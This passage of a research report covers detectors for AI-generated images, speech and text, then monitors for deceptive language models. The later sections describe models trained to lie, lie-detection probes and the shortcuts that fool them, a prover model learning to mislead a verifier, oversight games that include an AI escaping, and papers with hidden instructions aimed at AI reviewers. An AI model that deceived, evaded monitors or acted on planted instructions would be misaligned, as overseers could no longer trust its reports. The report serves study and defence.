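The detector forgot surprisingly little even when it trained only on new images. A smaller network, ResNet-50, forgot more. Its AUROC on generators released so far was 82.1% after training only on new images, compared with 92.0% after training on all images. A small number of old images is enough to limit the loss. By the last update, the archive of 10,000 held only about 300 images per old generator, instead of the original 4,000.

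The method in the last row uses all the fakes from the previous group, half of those from the group before, a third of those from the one before that, and so on. This is a hall of fame weighted toward recent opponents, which limits how much the older generators' fakes dilute those from the newest.

Dropping the old images also made the detector worse on future generators. This suggests that old fakes contain clues that remain useful, but the detector may just have needed more training. When Pellegrini and colleagues used all the images but started each update from the original DINOv2 model, the detector scored 91.2% on the next generators, no better than with new images only.

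Other studies differ on how serious forgetting is. In *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026), nearly all the established methods reached almost 100% on new generators, but their results on old ones often declined, especially after a switch from GANs to diffusion models. In *DECODE*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) report much better results with a method designed to prevent forgetting. Their detector learned 19 sets of fakes one after another, with an average accuracy of 99.4% and 0.4% forgetting. It also classified 95.4% of images correctly in a test on 11 unseen generators.

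Developers may not need to store the old fakes. *EvoKnow* (2026) describes a detector that adds a small separate component for each new stage of training and keeps summary statistics instead of old generated images. This could help a company that has to delete its users' uploads.

Retraining on a new dataset can also hurt results on an old benchmark. Training on REALIS lowered RINE's AUROC on GenImage, a 2023 benchmark, from 97% to 88%, and that of SAFE, another detector, from 89% to 78%. A company that tested only on its newest dataset would miss these drops.

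### How much delay costs

Even a perfect update does nothing for the fakes that arrive before it. As an illustration, suppose that all fakes come from the newest generator. A new generator appears every T weeks, and the company takes L weeks to retrain its detector and release the update. The detector catches a share r₀ of the generator's fakes before the update and r₁ after it. Over each period of T weeks, it spends L weeks at r₀ and the rest at r₁, so on average it catches

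r₁ − (r₁ − r₀) × L/T.

Suppose that r₁ is 90%, r₀ is 50% and a new generator appears every 12 weeks:

- If an update takes six weeks, the detector catches 70% of fakes on average.
- If it takes three weeks, the detector catches 80%.
- If it takes 12 weeks or more, the detector catches 50%, because the next generator is already out when the update arrives. It is then always behind on the newest generator, however good the updates are.

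Under this formula, if updates take nine of the 12 weeks, raising r₀ by ten points adds 7.5 points to the average, while raising r₁ by ten points adds only 2.5. A company that updates slowly therefore gains more from getting better at catching unfamiliar fakes, while one that updates quickly gains more from training thoroughly on each new generator.

Many fakes come from older generators. If only a quarter come from the newest one and the detector catches 90% of the rest, its average detection rate with a six-week delay is 85% instead of 70%. But the higher average helps little if the most harmful fakes come from forgers who switch to each new generator as soon as it appears.

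Computing time need not cause much of the delay. Training the best detector in the original AI-GenBench study through all nine updates took 26 hours on one graphics card. The release schedule can matter more: BitMind collects new fakes within hours, but the releases of its image detector that Miyachi and Uys compared were nine and 13 weeks apart. If a generator appears at a random time in a 13-week gap, the average wait for the next release is six and a half weeks, even if the company needs no time to prepare that release.

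### What an update requires

A developer first has to get images from the new generator. This is easy if the model is free to download, but many popular generators are available only through a website or a paid service. For DALL-E 2, Epstein and colleagues had to collect images from Reddit and crop the bottom 16 pixels to remove a visible watermark that would have identified the fakes. They had 2,000 training images from DALL-E 2, compared with 100,000 from one version of Midjourney. A company can also change a closed generator without announcing it, so a developer may not know that the detector needs updating.

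Images that a developer generates come with reliable labels, but images collected from the web may not. If a forger uses a private generator, the developer may have no labelled examples from it, because nobody labels fakes that go unnoticed.

The developer also needs a separate set of images to test the update. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tried four ways of training FOX's image model, and all four had an AUROC above 99% on images like those in the training data. On five other generators, the AUROCs ranged from 95.0% to 99.7%. The best version was the one they had selected using an independent set of images. A company that tests updates only on images like its training data could easily release the worst of the four.

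Retraining on all the images, old and new, costs more each time. If each period adds the same number of images, the ninth round uses nine times as many as the first. The nine rounds together use 45 times as many as the first, compared with nine times if each round used only new images. Pellegrini and colleagues calculate that after 20 years, an update with a shrinking share of old images would cost about 12% as much as full retraining. For a detector as small as theirs, even full retraining is cheap. Paying staff to find new generators, collect and check images, and test every update for false alarms probably costs more.

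## Do speech and text detectors show the same pattern?

Speech detectors, much like image detectors, do very well on familiar benchmarks but often fail on recordings from the internet. The best commercial text detectors have held up better, even against new language models, although they more often miss text that imitates a particular writer. Text also offers the best evidence on real contests between generators and detectors, because in some competitions one group of teams enters generators and another enters detectors.

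### The ASVspoof contests

The longest record for speech comes from ASVspoof, a series of contests that began in 2015. The name refers to automatic speaker verification, software that checks a caller's identity by voice. An attacker can try to fool it with text-to-speech, with voice conversion (which makes one person's speech sound like another's) or by replaying a recording of the real person. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ASVspoof 2021*, describe how the first four contests differed:

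- In 2015, the fakes were text-to-speech and voice conversion.
- In 2017, they were replayed recordings.
- In 2019, the contest covered all three kinds, and some of the generators were neural networks. The speech was still clean, and the replays took place in simulated rooms.
- In 2021, the organisers sent speech over real telephone and internet connections and replayed recordings in real rooms. They also added compressed deepfakes like those that people post on social media. Teams got no new training data and had to use the clean recordings from 2019.

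Because of these changes, the scores do not form a single trend. The 2021 telephone task, for example, used the same 13 generators as in 2019, so good results there show that detectors can work over a phone line but do not show whether they work on newer synthetic voices. The organisers' first summary, *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), described the results on telephone speech and deepfakes as close to those of earlier contests. Liu and colleagues' fuller analysis found that the deepfake detectors handled compression fairly well but did not generalise across recordings from different sources.

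The fifth contest, in 2024, changed even more. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) report in *ASVspoof 5* that the organisers replaced studio recordings of about 100 speakers with recordings of nearly 2,000 people on many different devices. One group of contributors built voice generators, and the organisers trained several detectors on the output. A second group then practised against these detectors, tuning its own generators to fool them. Some of the fakes also went through adversarial filters, which distort the sound to mislead a detector.

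Teams could enter under closed rules, which limited them to the contest's training data, or open rules, which also allowed outside data and large pre-trained speech models.

| Detector | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| RawNet2, an older design | 36.0% |
| AASIST, an older design | 29.1% |
| Best entry, closed rules | 8.6% |
| Best entry, open rules | 2.6% |

The pre-trained models seem to account for most of the difference in error rates between the open and closed rules. The team that won under open rules had an error rate of 14.3% under closed rules. Another team, which used no pre-trained model, had an error rate of 9.2% under both.

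AASIST's equal error rate rose from 1.9% on the 2019 test recordings to 29.1% on a later test. Each time, it was trained on data from the same contest as the test, so the rise shows how much harder the test had become. But the attacks, speakers and recording quality all changed at once, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from better generators. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) adds that the evaluation itself has become more complex, which makes comparisons harder to interpret.

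The main score changed too. ASVspoof 5 ranked entries by a cost instead of the equal error rate:

cost = 1.9 × (share of genuine recordings flagged) + (share of fakes missed).

The organisers assumed that 5% of recordings are fake and that missing a fake is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Genuine recordings are then 19 times as common as fakes, so the false alarm rate still gets nearly twice the weight of the miss rate. A detector that flags 5% of genuine recordings and misses 10% of fakes has a cost of 0.195.

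Each entry's official cost was calculated at the threshold that gave the lowest value. Wang and colleagues also calculated the cost at a fixed threshold derived from the same assumptions. At that threshold, the winning open entry accepted every fake because its scores were on the wrong scale. Speech detectors, like image detectors, can rank items almost perfectly and still be useless at their default threshold.

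*ASVspoof 5* (2026) gives the final results for 53 teams. Many of their detectors worked well overall but did worse on fakes with adversarial filters and on speech that a neural network had compressed. The contest fell short of coevolution because the attackers adapted to the practice detectors, but those detectors were never updated in response.

### Voices found online

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ITW*, collected 28 hours of genuine and fake speech by 180 public figures from seven social media platforms, in 14 languages. They ran 11 detectors on it without retraining them on the new material, and also on the 2019 contest data and an older collection of English speech from YouTube. These are the equal error rates for four of the detectors:

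| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | English, YouTube | 14 languages, seven platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.9% | 52.1% | 41.9% |
| XLSR+AASIST | 0.2% | 7.3% | 49.4% |
| ML_SSLFG | 0.5% | 5.1% | 40.5% |
| ALLM4ADD | 0.4% | 27.0% | 43.7% |

XLSR+AASIST and ML_SSLFG build on pre-trained speech models, and ALLM4ADD is a language model that accepts audio. These newer designs did better than AASIST on the YouTube recordings. On the new collection, however, all 11 detectors had error rates between 40% and 50%. Random guessing would give 50%.

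Li and colleagues then trained XLSR+AASIST on eight datasets. Training on SpoofCeleb worked best, reducing the error rate on the new collection from 49.4% to 27.7%. Training on ASVspoof 5 reduced it only to 42.9% and raised the error rate on the 2019 data from 0.2% to 16.9%. A newer and harder training set was therefore not a substitute for the old one, which was also true for image detectors.

As with the images from X, the collection includes only those fakes that somebody noticed. Some were labeled fake because the speaker said something wildly out of character, although the researchers checked such cases and left out doubtful ones. The share of fakes also differs greatly between platforms. It is 8% for clips from YouTube and 86% for those from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, so a detector that reacts to the way a platform processes sound could get a misleadingly high or low score.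 Results for single languages are especially unreliable. Some languages have very few clips, and ML_SSLFG had an error rate of 1.4% in Hebrew and 80.4% in French.

Language, compression and generators all differ from the older tests, so these results can't show how much newer voices contributed. *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the generators. It measured the distance between the features a detector extracts from new recordings and those from a reference set, and found that this distance tended to be greater for newer text-to-speech systems than for older ones. Fine-tuning the detector on four or eight hours of new speech made it more robust to similar fakes, much as retraining helped image detectors.

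### Text detectors since 2023

Early text detectors performed poorly. OpenAI released a classifier for AI-written text in 2023 and withdrew it the same year because it was not accurate enough. In Liang's experiment, other detectors wrongly flagged most of the essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written.

Researchers then built stricter tests. RAID, a benchmark from 2024, covers several kinds of writing and includes text altered to avoid detection. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a contest based on RAID, each detector had to keep its false positive rate at 5%. One team's system first checked whether a text had been altered and tried to undo the changes before judging it. Another team's system looked for the point in a text where the author changes.

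*Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) describes a contest with two tasks. In the first, teams had to tell AI text from human text, and five of the 11 scored above 0.99 out of 1. In the second, they had to name the model that wrote an AI text. The best team scored 0.95, but a team with 0.99 on the first task scored only 0.46 on the second. Detectors can therefore recognise AI text without telling the models apart, perhaps because the models write alike. If so, a detector has a fair chance of recognising text from a new model. The contest does not test this directly, because teams needed examples of each model's writing to learn to name it.

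The best-known independent test of commercial detectors comes from *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago. They used 1,992 human passages of six kinds, from novel excerpts to restaurant reviews, and had four language models write matching ones. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*. Jabarian and Imas then ran three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on all the passages.

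The commercial detectors did much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, reports that Pangram made almost no errors of either kind, while open-source detection wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text. Jabarian and Imas suggest that a school or employer should decide how many false accusations it can accept and then choose a detector that stays within that limit. With a limit of 0.5%, Pangram was the only detector that still detected AI text accurately.

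Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on text from newer models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human texts were 495 passages written before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. The models wrote some passages in response to a simple request and others in imitation of a particular author.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
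|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Ordinary AI passages missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI passages in a particular author's style missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |

So ordinary AI text was still easy to detect about ten months after the Chicago study, even when it came from new models. The two studies used different passages, so comparing them can't show small changes in accuracy, but it does rule out a collapse like the one in image detection on X.

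Even with zero errors in 495 passages, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 0.6% if the passages were independent, and possibly higher because five passages by the same author are not fully independent. Originality.ai's errors were mostly in fiction, where it flagged about one human passage in ten.

All three detectors missed 24% to 29% of the imitated scientific passages but at most 5% of the imitated fiction. Scientific papers follow strict conventions, which may leave less room for the habits of a human or AI writer to show. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes label a text "mixed", which Epoch AI counted as a miss. Counting these labels as detections lowers the two detectors' miss rates to 6% and 9%.

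These passages were all about 500 words long. Detectors are usually less accurate on shorter texts, so the results may not apply to a two-sentence comment. But in a contest run by NIST, the US standards agency, the best entries separated human and AI text almost perfectly, even though no text was longer than 250 words.

### NIST's contest between generators and detectors

The NIST contest is also one of the few in which both sides could adapt. According to *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025), generator teams received topics with about 25 news articles each and had to summarise the articles so that nobody could tell the summaries from human ones. Detector teams saw only the summaries and gave each a score between 0 and 1. Six generator teams and 11 detector teams took part, and four teams entered both sides.

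Generators had two rounds and detectors had three. In the first detector round, NIST generated all the AI summaries itself with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The second detector round added the generator teams' first entries, and the third added their second entries.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summaries | 64 | 430 | 1,503 |
| Human summaries | 40 | 100 | 180 |
| Detector teams, without NIST | 11 | 8 | 6 |
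| Detector entries | 50 | 137 | 161 |

The detectors' AUROCs moved closer to 100% in each round, and Iyer and colleagues conclude that detectors generally improved. They are probably right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because weak teams may have been more likely to drop out, the test sets changed, and the results count entries rather than teams. One team submitted 8 of the 50 entries in the first round and 92 of the 161 in the third, so the quality of that team's systems could change the overall results.

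Another team entered one detector per round, so its progress is easier to follow. Its detectors' AUROC on GPT-4's summaries rose from 93.8% in the first round to 99.7% in the third. The third-round detector did just as well on many entries from five of the six generator teams.

There is less evidence that the generators improved. Only three of the six teams returned for the second round, and all three had also entered detectors. Iyer and colleagues list the 27 most lopsided wins for generators in the last detector round. Of these, 20 went to first-round generators, six to second-round generators and one to GPT-4. Some of the losing detectors were near-copies of each other, so the exact counts mean little, but the newer generators clearly did not dominate the list.

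A more capable model was not necessarily harder to detect either. In the first round, detectors' AUROCs on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly. AUROCs varied far more between detectors. On GPT-4, one detector had an AUROC of 100% and another had 37%, which is worse than guessing.

Some generators evaded most detectors, and a few detectors caught text from almost every generator. The lowest AUROC for any detector against a single generator was 0.8%, which means the detector nearly always rated human summaries as more likely to be fake than the generated ones. It had picked up a real difference but scored it in the wrong direction, as the video detector Effort did on clips from Grok Imagine.

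Two generator rounds are too few to show whether the contest would settle into steady progress, cycling or a win for one side. NIST's *GenAI Text Challenge Evaluation Plan* for 2026 keeps the generator and detector teams and adds a third kind, "prompters", who write prompts.

### PAN and ELOQUENT

A second two-sided contest has run every year since 2024. Teams at PAN, a long-running series of text analysis contests, enter detectors, and teams at its partner ELOQUENT submit texts meant to fool them. The task is named Voight-Kampff, after the machine in the film *Blade Runner* that distinguishes humans from replicants (*Overview of PAN 2026*, 2026).

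The writers' side started badly in 2024, when only one of its four submissions fooled the detectors more often than ordinary GPT-3.5 output did, according to *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (2026), a paper by one of the teams on that side. In 2025, the best score was about 13 times the previous year's. The same generators were available in both years, so the paper attributes the improvement to how teams used them and processed the text afterwards.

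Part of the jump may have come from the rules, because detectors in 2025 had to judge each text on its own, which was harder than the 2024 task. Still, the writers' progress shows that a language model's age is a poor guide to how hard its text is to detect, because people can get better at evading detectors while the model stays the same.

The best detectors did well too. The 2025 winner, which had trained partly on altered text, scored 0.989 out of 1. A simple baseline that used only the frequency of short sequences in a text scored 0.922. The writers faced a panel of detectors, so they could do better against the weaker ones even if the best detector still caught them.

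*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a Voight-Kampff detector built from 44 general measures, such as the variety of a text's vocabulary. In a related task, the team had found that some more specific clues separated human and AI text very well in training, but depended on a particular generator and never appeared in texts from a new domain. It therefore left such clues out and used measures that can be calculated for any text. The choice resembles the one between grid patterns and wrong shadows in images, where the more lasting clue may be the weaker one. Even a measure that can always be calculated will not necessarily separate human from AI text on new material.

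Each year, both sides can read about the other's winning methods and prepare for them. This makes the series a good setting for reciprocal adaptation, although it has run for only three years and the rules have changed during that time.

### AI-written papers and AI reviewers

Contest organisers set the rules and keep both sides playing. Scientific publishing offers a case outside the laboratory. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 230 publications and institutional records on how authors and reviewers use AI. The comparison is loose because the detector's role is filled mainly by AI reviewers, which judge a paper's quality rather than whether a machine wrote it.

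The sequence runs roughly like this:

- AI makes papers faster and cheaper to write, and the number of submissions rises.
- Reviewers can't keep up, so they and some conferences turn to AI for help. The AI conference AAAI ran a large pilot of AI reviews for its 2026 meeting.
- Some authors adapt to the AI reviewers. Researchers have found public manuscripts with hidden instructions addressed to them.
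- Conferences respond with new rules, checks on submissions and detection tools.
- Authors may then find ways around the new controls.

Wang, Li and colleagues call a use of AI an arms race only if one party acts, another responds, and the response changes the incentives or abilities for the next move. This is close to Janzen's definition of coevolution. The hidden instructions were a response to AI reviewing, and the new safeguards were a response to such manipulation, so the case includes the return step that simple pursuit lacks.

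The evidence is good for the first four steps but much weaker for the last, because few studies have followed what authors did after a conference introduced its rules. Single studies also rarely cover a whole sequence, so the links between steps often rest on separate studies. The evidence from publishing therefore shows at least one round of action and response, but not yet the long series that biologists have found in pond mud.

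The survey also warns that a fixed test can make an AI reviewer look more reliable than it is. Authors who can query the reviewer can revise a paper until its score improves, without improving the science. A company that tests its text detector only on unaltered chatbot output can also overestimate how reliable the detector is.

### Why text detectors have held up better

Part of the contrast with images comes from what researchers tested. The worst image results are for static detectors, most of them free to download, while the best text results are for commercial products whose makers update them. The open-source text detectors in the Chicago study did as badly as many image detectors. A fair comparison, using regularly updated detectors for both images and text, would probably show a smaller gap.

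But text also has advantages for detection. One is that an essay contains the same words after ten rounds of copying and pasting, whereas websites keep compressing pictures. A detector can therefore look for the same clues it learned in training.

Chatbots also have a recognisable style. It seems to come largely from post-training, since Anand and colleagues found that detectors caught far more text from post-trained models than from base models. As long as companies keep training chatbots in similar ways, new models may share much of the old models' style. This would explain why plain output from new models has remained easy to catch, and why imitating a specific author makes detection harder.

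Training data are also easier to get for text detectors. Most AI text comes from a few popular chatbots, and a detector company can use them to generate as many examples as it needs, on the same topics as its human texts. Image forgers can choose from many more tools, including ones they have modified themselves.

Many people who use a chatbot make no effort to hide it, and tests with ordinary prompts apply best to them. People who try to avoid detection are more like the writers at ELOQUENT, who quickly got better at evading detectors without using better models.

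None of these advantages helps much with text that a person and a chatbot wrote together. NIST left such text out of its contest, and each of Epoch AI's passages was written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. Jabarian and Imas point out that an institution may allow AI for correcting grammar but not for writing, and that the two uses can be hard to separate. Even if a detector correctly finds signs of AI in an essay, a teacher may be unable to determine from the result whether the student broke the rules.

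## Can AI monitors keep up with deceptive language models?

When an AI agent reports that its code passed every test, readers already know that a machine wrote the report, but not whether it is honest. AI companies, outside evaluators and governments already use AI monitors to watch for problems like this, according to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026).

The company that trains a model often builds the monitor too, which gives it several advantages over a school or a social network:

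- It can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.
- It can read the model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it produces an answer.
- It can ask the model follow-up questions, or run it again in a slightly different situation.
- It can decide whether the monitor's verdicts influence the model's training.

The chain of thought is useful for monitoring because developers usually reward only the final answer. As *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains, the reasoning may therefore contain information that the answer leaves out, such as an intention to misbehave. *Monitoring monitorability* finds that models are generally easier to monitor when they reason for longer. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls this access to a model's reasoning fragile, because technical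 and commercial pressures could remove it.

### What counts as a lie

A language model's lies are much harder to label than fake images. An image detector's developer can generate a million fakes and know that every one is fake, but a model's wrong answer may be a deception or a mistake. *Misalignment classifiers* points out that the label therefore depends on the model that gave the answer as well as on the text.

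Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators just by its shape, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. Smith and colleagues mainly want to detect the poker player's kind of deception, but many test cases may be closer to the opossum's. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so by reflex, without considering what Alice will believe.

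Another problem is that researchers often get a model to lie by telling it to play a dishonest character, and it is unclear whether following that instruction counts as deception. A prompt may also change what the model treats as true, which would arguably make its false statement sincere.

Some detectors respond to more than falsehood. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes one that looks for a pattern in a model's answers to unrelated questions after a suspected lie. When the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying.

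In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) looked for evidence that models trained to lie believe the opposite of what they say. For example, one group of models had learned to treat the user as female but deny knowing the user's gender. The researchers asked for translations into French, where the grammar can depend on the speaker's gender. If the model chooses the feminine form, the belief affects more than its answers to direct questions. Across such tests, the better of the two base models behaved as trained in 78% of cases. Most older models built for this kind of research came with little evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about, so some earlier results for lie detectors are hard to interpret.

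### New kinds of lie

Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, collects several kinds of lie that language models told. Existing detectors often did little better than chance on it. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested more detectors on four of its datasets. Most were probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. The table compares the AUROC of a standard probe, trained on other examples of honesty and deception, with that of a probe trained on half of the dataset in question:

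| What the model lies about | Standard probe | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is a human or an AI | 84% | 100% |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 56% | 100% |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 31% | 82% |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 13% | 95% |

The activations therefore contain information that separates lies from honest answers, but the standard probe had not learned to use it. In the last row it nearly always rated the lies as more honest than the truth. Perhaps denials of knowledge resemble the honest answers in its training data. More complicated probes helped little. (The probes in the right-hand column also read the activations after a follow-up question, but this was not enough by itself. A probe that did so after training on other data scored only 12% in the last row.)

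In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a standard probe averaged an AUROC of 68.9% on ten datasets, and the best single replacement reached 72.1%. Choosing a probe to suit each dataset's type of deception gave 79.7%, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers picked each probe after seeing the results. They recommend that a company decide which kinds of deception worry it most and use probes made for those. This leaves the company exposed to kinds that nobody has thought of.

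Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested four detectors on 31 models. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. This is encouraging, because one might expect stronger models to be harder to read. But the three detectors that did not read the chain of thought did much worse on models that had been through training to lie. The table shows their results (guessing gives 50% on both measures):

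| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 85% | 52% | 75% |
| Probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% | 75% |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 62% |

The first probe could still rank lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold no longer suited the new material. Image and speech detectors have the same problem. When Cooney and colleagues repeated an earlier study that had reported catching at least 96% of lies at a 1% false positive rate, they found an error in how its code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73%.

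The fourth detector, a language model that reads the chain of thought, reached 82% on the trained lies. But the test favoured it because the researchers had kept only cases where the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning.

### Shortcuts in lie detection

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason, like the image detector that learned to look for a grid pattern. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) told models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted the characters' false statements as lies because users receive the same misinformation whatever its cause. Most earlier probes seemed to detect these statements well, with AUROCs of 86% to 94%. But the truthful answers came from an ordinary assistant, so a probe could do well by recognising that the model was playing a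 character.

The researchers therefore placed both the true and the false answers after the same instruction to play the character. The "did you lie?" probe's score fell from 90% to 33%, while two other probes stayed close to 90%.

Another test separated truth from obedience. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appeared in round brackets, and the wrong answer, 11, in square ones. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful, presumably because in their training data the honest answers were also the obedient ones. (The exception was no better as a lie detector, with an AUROC of only 20% on the original role-play answers.)

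Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples in which truth and obedience conflicted. It scored 98% on the characters and 100% on the obedience test. The second score is unsurprising because they designed the training data to address that problem, but the first suggests that removing known shortcuts makes a probe more general. Unknown shortcuts probably remain, since on a newer model, Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests for known shortcuts but scored only 17% on the characters.

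### Training a checker against a prover

These detectors learned from a fixed set of lies. A developer can also train the detector and the language model against each other, as in a GAN. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large language model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. It earned rewards for convincing solutions, which had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the misleading role. A much smaller model, the verifier, judged whether each solution was correct.

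The game went through several rounds:

- At first, the verifier trained only on solutions from the original prover. The misleading prover then learned to write wrong solutions that scored as well as correct ones, although many contained several obvious mistakes.
- In each later round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from the original prover and from all earlier rounds in equal shares, much like a hall of fame. They then trained a new prover against it.
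- As the rounds went on, the misleading prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. The verifier also got better at picking a correct solution from a mixture of right and wrong ones.

The verifier's robustness depended on its size. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every separate attack after the first round, at least for the 8,000 training steps the researchers allowed. One with a thousandth could still be fooled until round 4, and with a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust either, perhaps because the prover could more easily predict its mistakes, though poor settings may explain this instead.

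People checked the solutions under a time limit. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds, even though the training had used only the small verifier's judgments. Without the verifier's help, they may have become worse at judging the misleading prover's solutions even as the verifier improved, but the evidence for this decline comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

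The helpful prover wrote clearer solutions but solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer. That model's solutions became very hard for people to follow.

### A reviewer that changes with the writers

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, applied a similar idea to tasks without an answer key, such as writing scientific papers. Their system repeatedly edits the code of AI agents and keeps the better versions. Some agents write papers and others review them. After one reviewer has graded all papers for a while, a challenger that does better on a fixed test can replace it. The test mainly measures how well a reviewer predicts people's real decisions to accept or reject papers. After a replacement, the system discards the old reviewer's grades, since the two reviewers' standards may differ.

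A comparison system always used the same reviewer to grade its writers. A reviewer from this system accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. To correct this kind of bias, Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, then rewarded its possible successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of papers by the writers that had evolved with it. It still agreed with 80% of the real decisions, somewhat fewer than the more lenient reviewer did.

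Half of the human papers in the test had actually been accepted. Combined with the 80% accuracy, this means the new reviewer rejected about 38% of the papers it should have accepted and accepted only about 2% of those it should have rejected. It removed the bias largely by becoming strict with everyone. It also accepted only 10% of papers by the writer from the comparison system, so the similar acceptance rates do not hold for every AI writer. Equal rates are also not necessarily fair, because nobody knows how many of the AI papers deserved acceptance.

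The writers also improved by one measure. No human reviewed their papers, but a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of them, versus 21.8% for the comparison system. Acceptance also rose among reviewers from outside the new system, which makes it less likely that the writers had only learned what one reviewer accepts.

Both experiments used a reference from outside the contest to keep the judge accurate, either known answers in mathematics or real decisions on papers. A monitor for lies has no equally good reference, because researchers often can't tell what a model believes.

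### Monitors that are weaker than the model

A small verifier did well against a much larger prover in school mathematics, but checking may be harder in other tasks. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side deceives or persuades and the other oversees it. They measured strength with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

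1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer that is 400 points weaker at the game therefore wins one time in 11. But a model's general ability, which the researchers took from public votes on chatbot answers, does not translate equally into skill at every game. They estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model's general rating were 400 points higher:

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
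|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two models is arguing for the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Code | Find a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, while an overseer acting at random in the other games would almost never win.

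These estimates already account for help from intermediate models. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the oversight game, and that the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally able model. It then has a 50% chance of success against a model 400 points stronger. If the gap is split into two 200-point steps, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time, so the intermediate model helps. Without the initial advantage, a single 400-point step succeeds 9% of the time, and two 200-point steps both succeed only 6% of the time. Nested oversight therefore helps only if the game favours the overseer.

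In three of the four games, greater general ability improved oversight more than deception or persuasion. Code was the exception, though more capable models mostly improved at writing a malicious function that worked, not at hiding it. An overseer that gets stronger along with the model it oversees may therefore catch up in some tasks. The games used older models that were instructed to deceive, and the nested results are calculations, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about today's systems.

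A capable monitor also has to be used. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. A company with good monitoring tools can still have a large gap if it decides that using them takes too much time or money.

### Keeping monitors out of training

Training a model against a monitor can teach it to pass the monitor's checks instead of being honest. A developer can avoid this by using the monitor only to test finished models. This removes the return step of coevolution, because the model does not adapt to the monitor that responds to it.

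*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the difference. Suppose that only 10% of a company's ideas for training an AI produce an aligned one, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the company trains models without using the test, then tests them and discards those that fail, the probability that a model which passes is aligned is

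(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

If it instead trains a model to pass the test, passing may no longer mean much, and the probability could stay near 10%.

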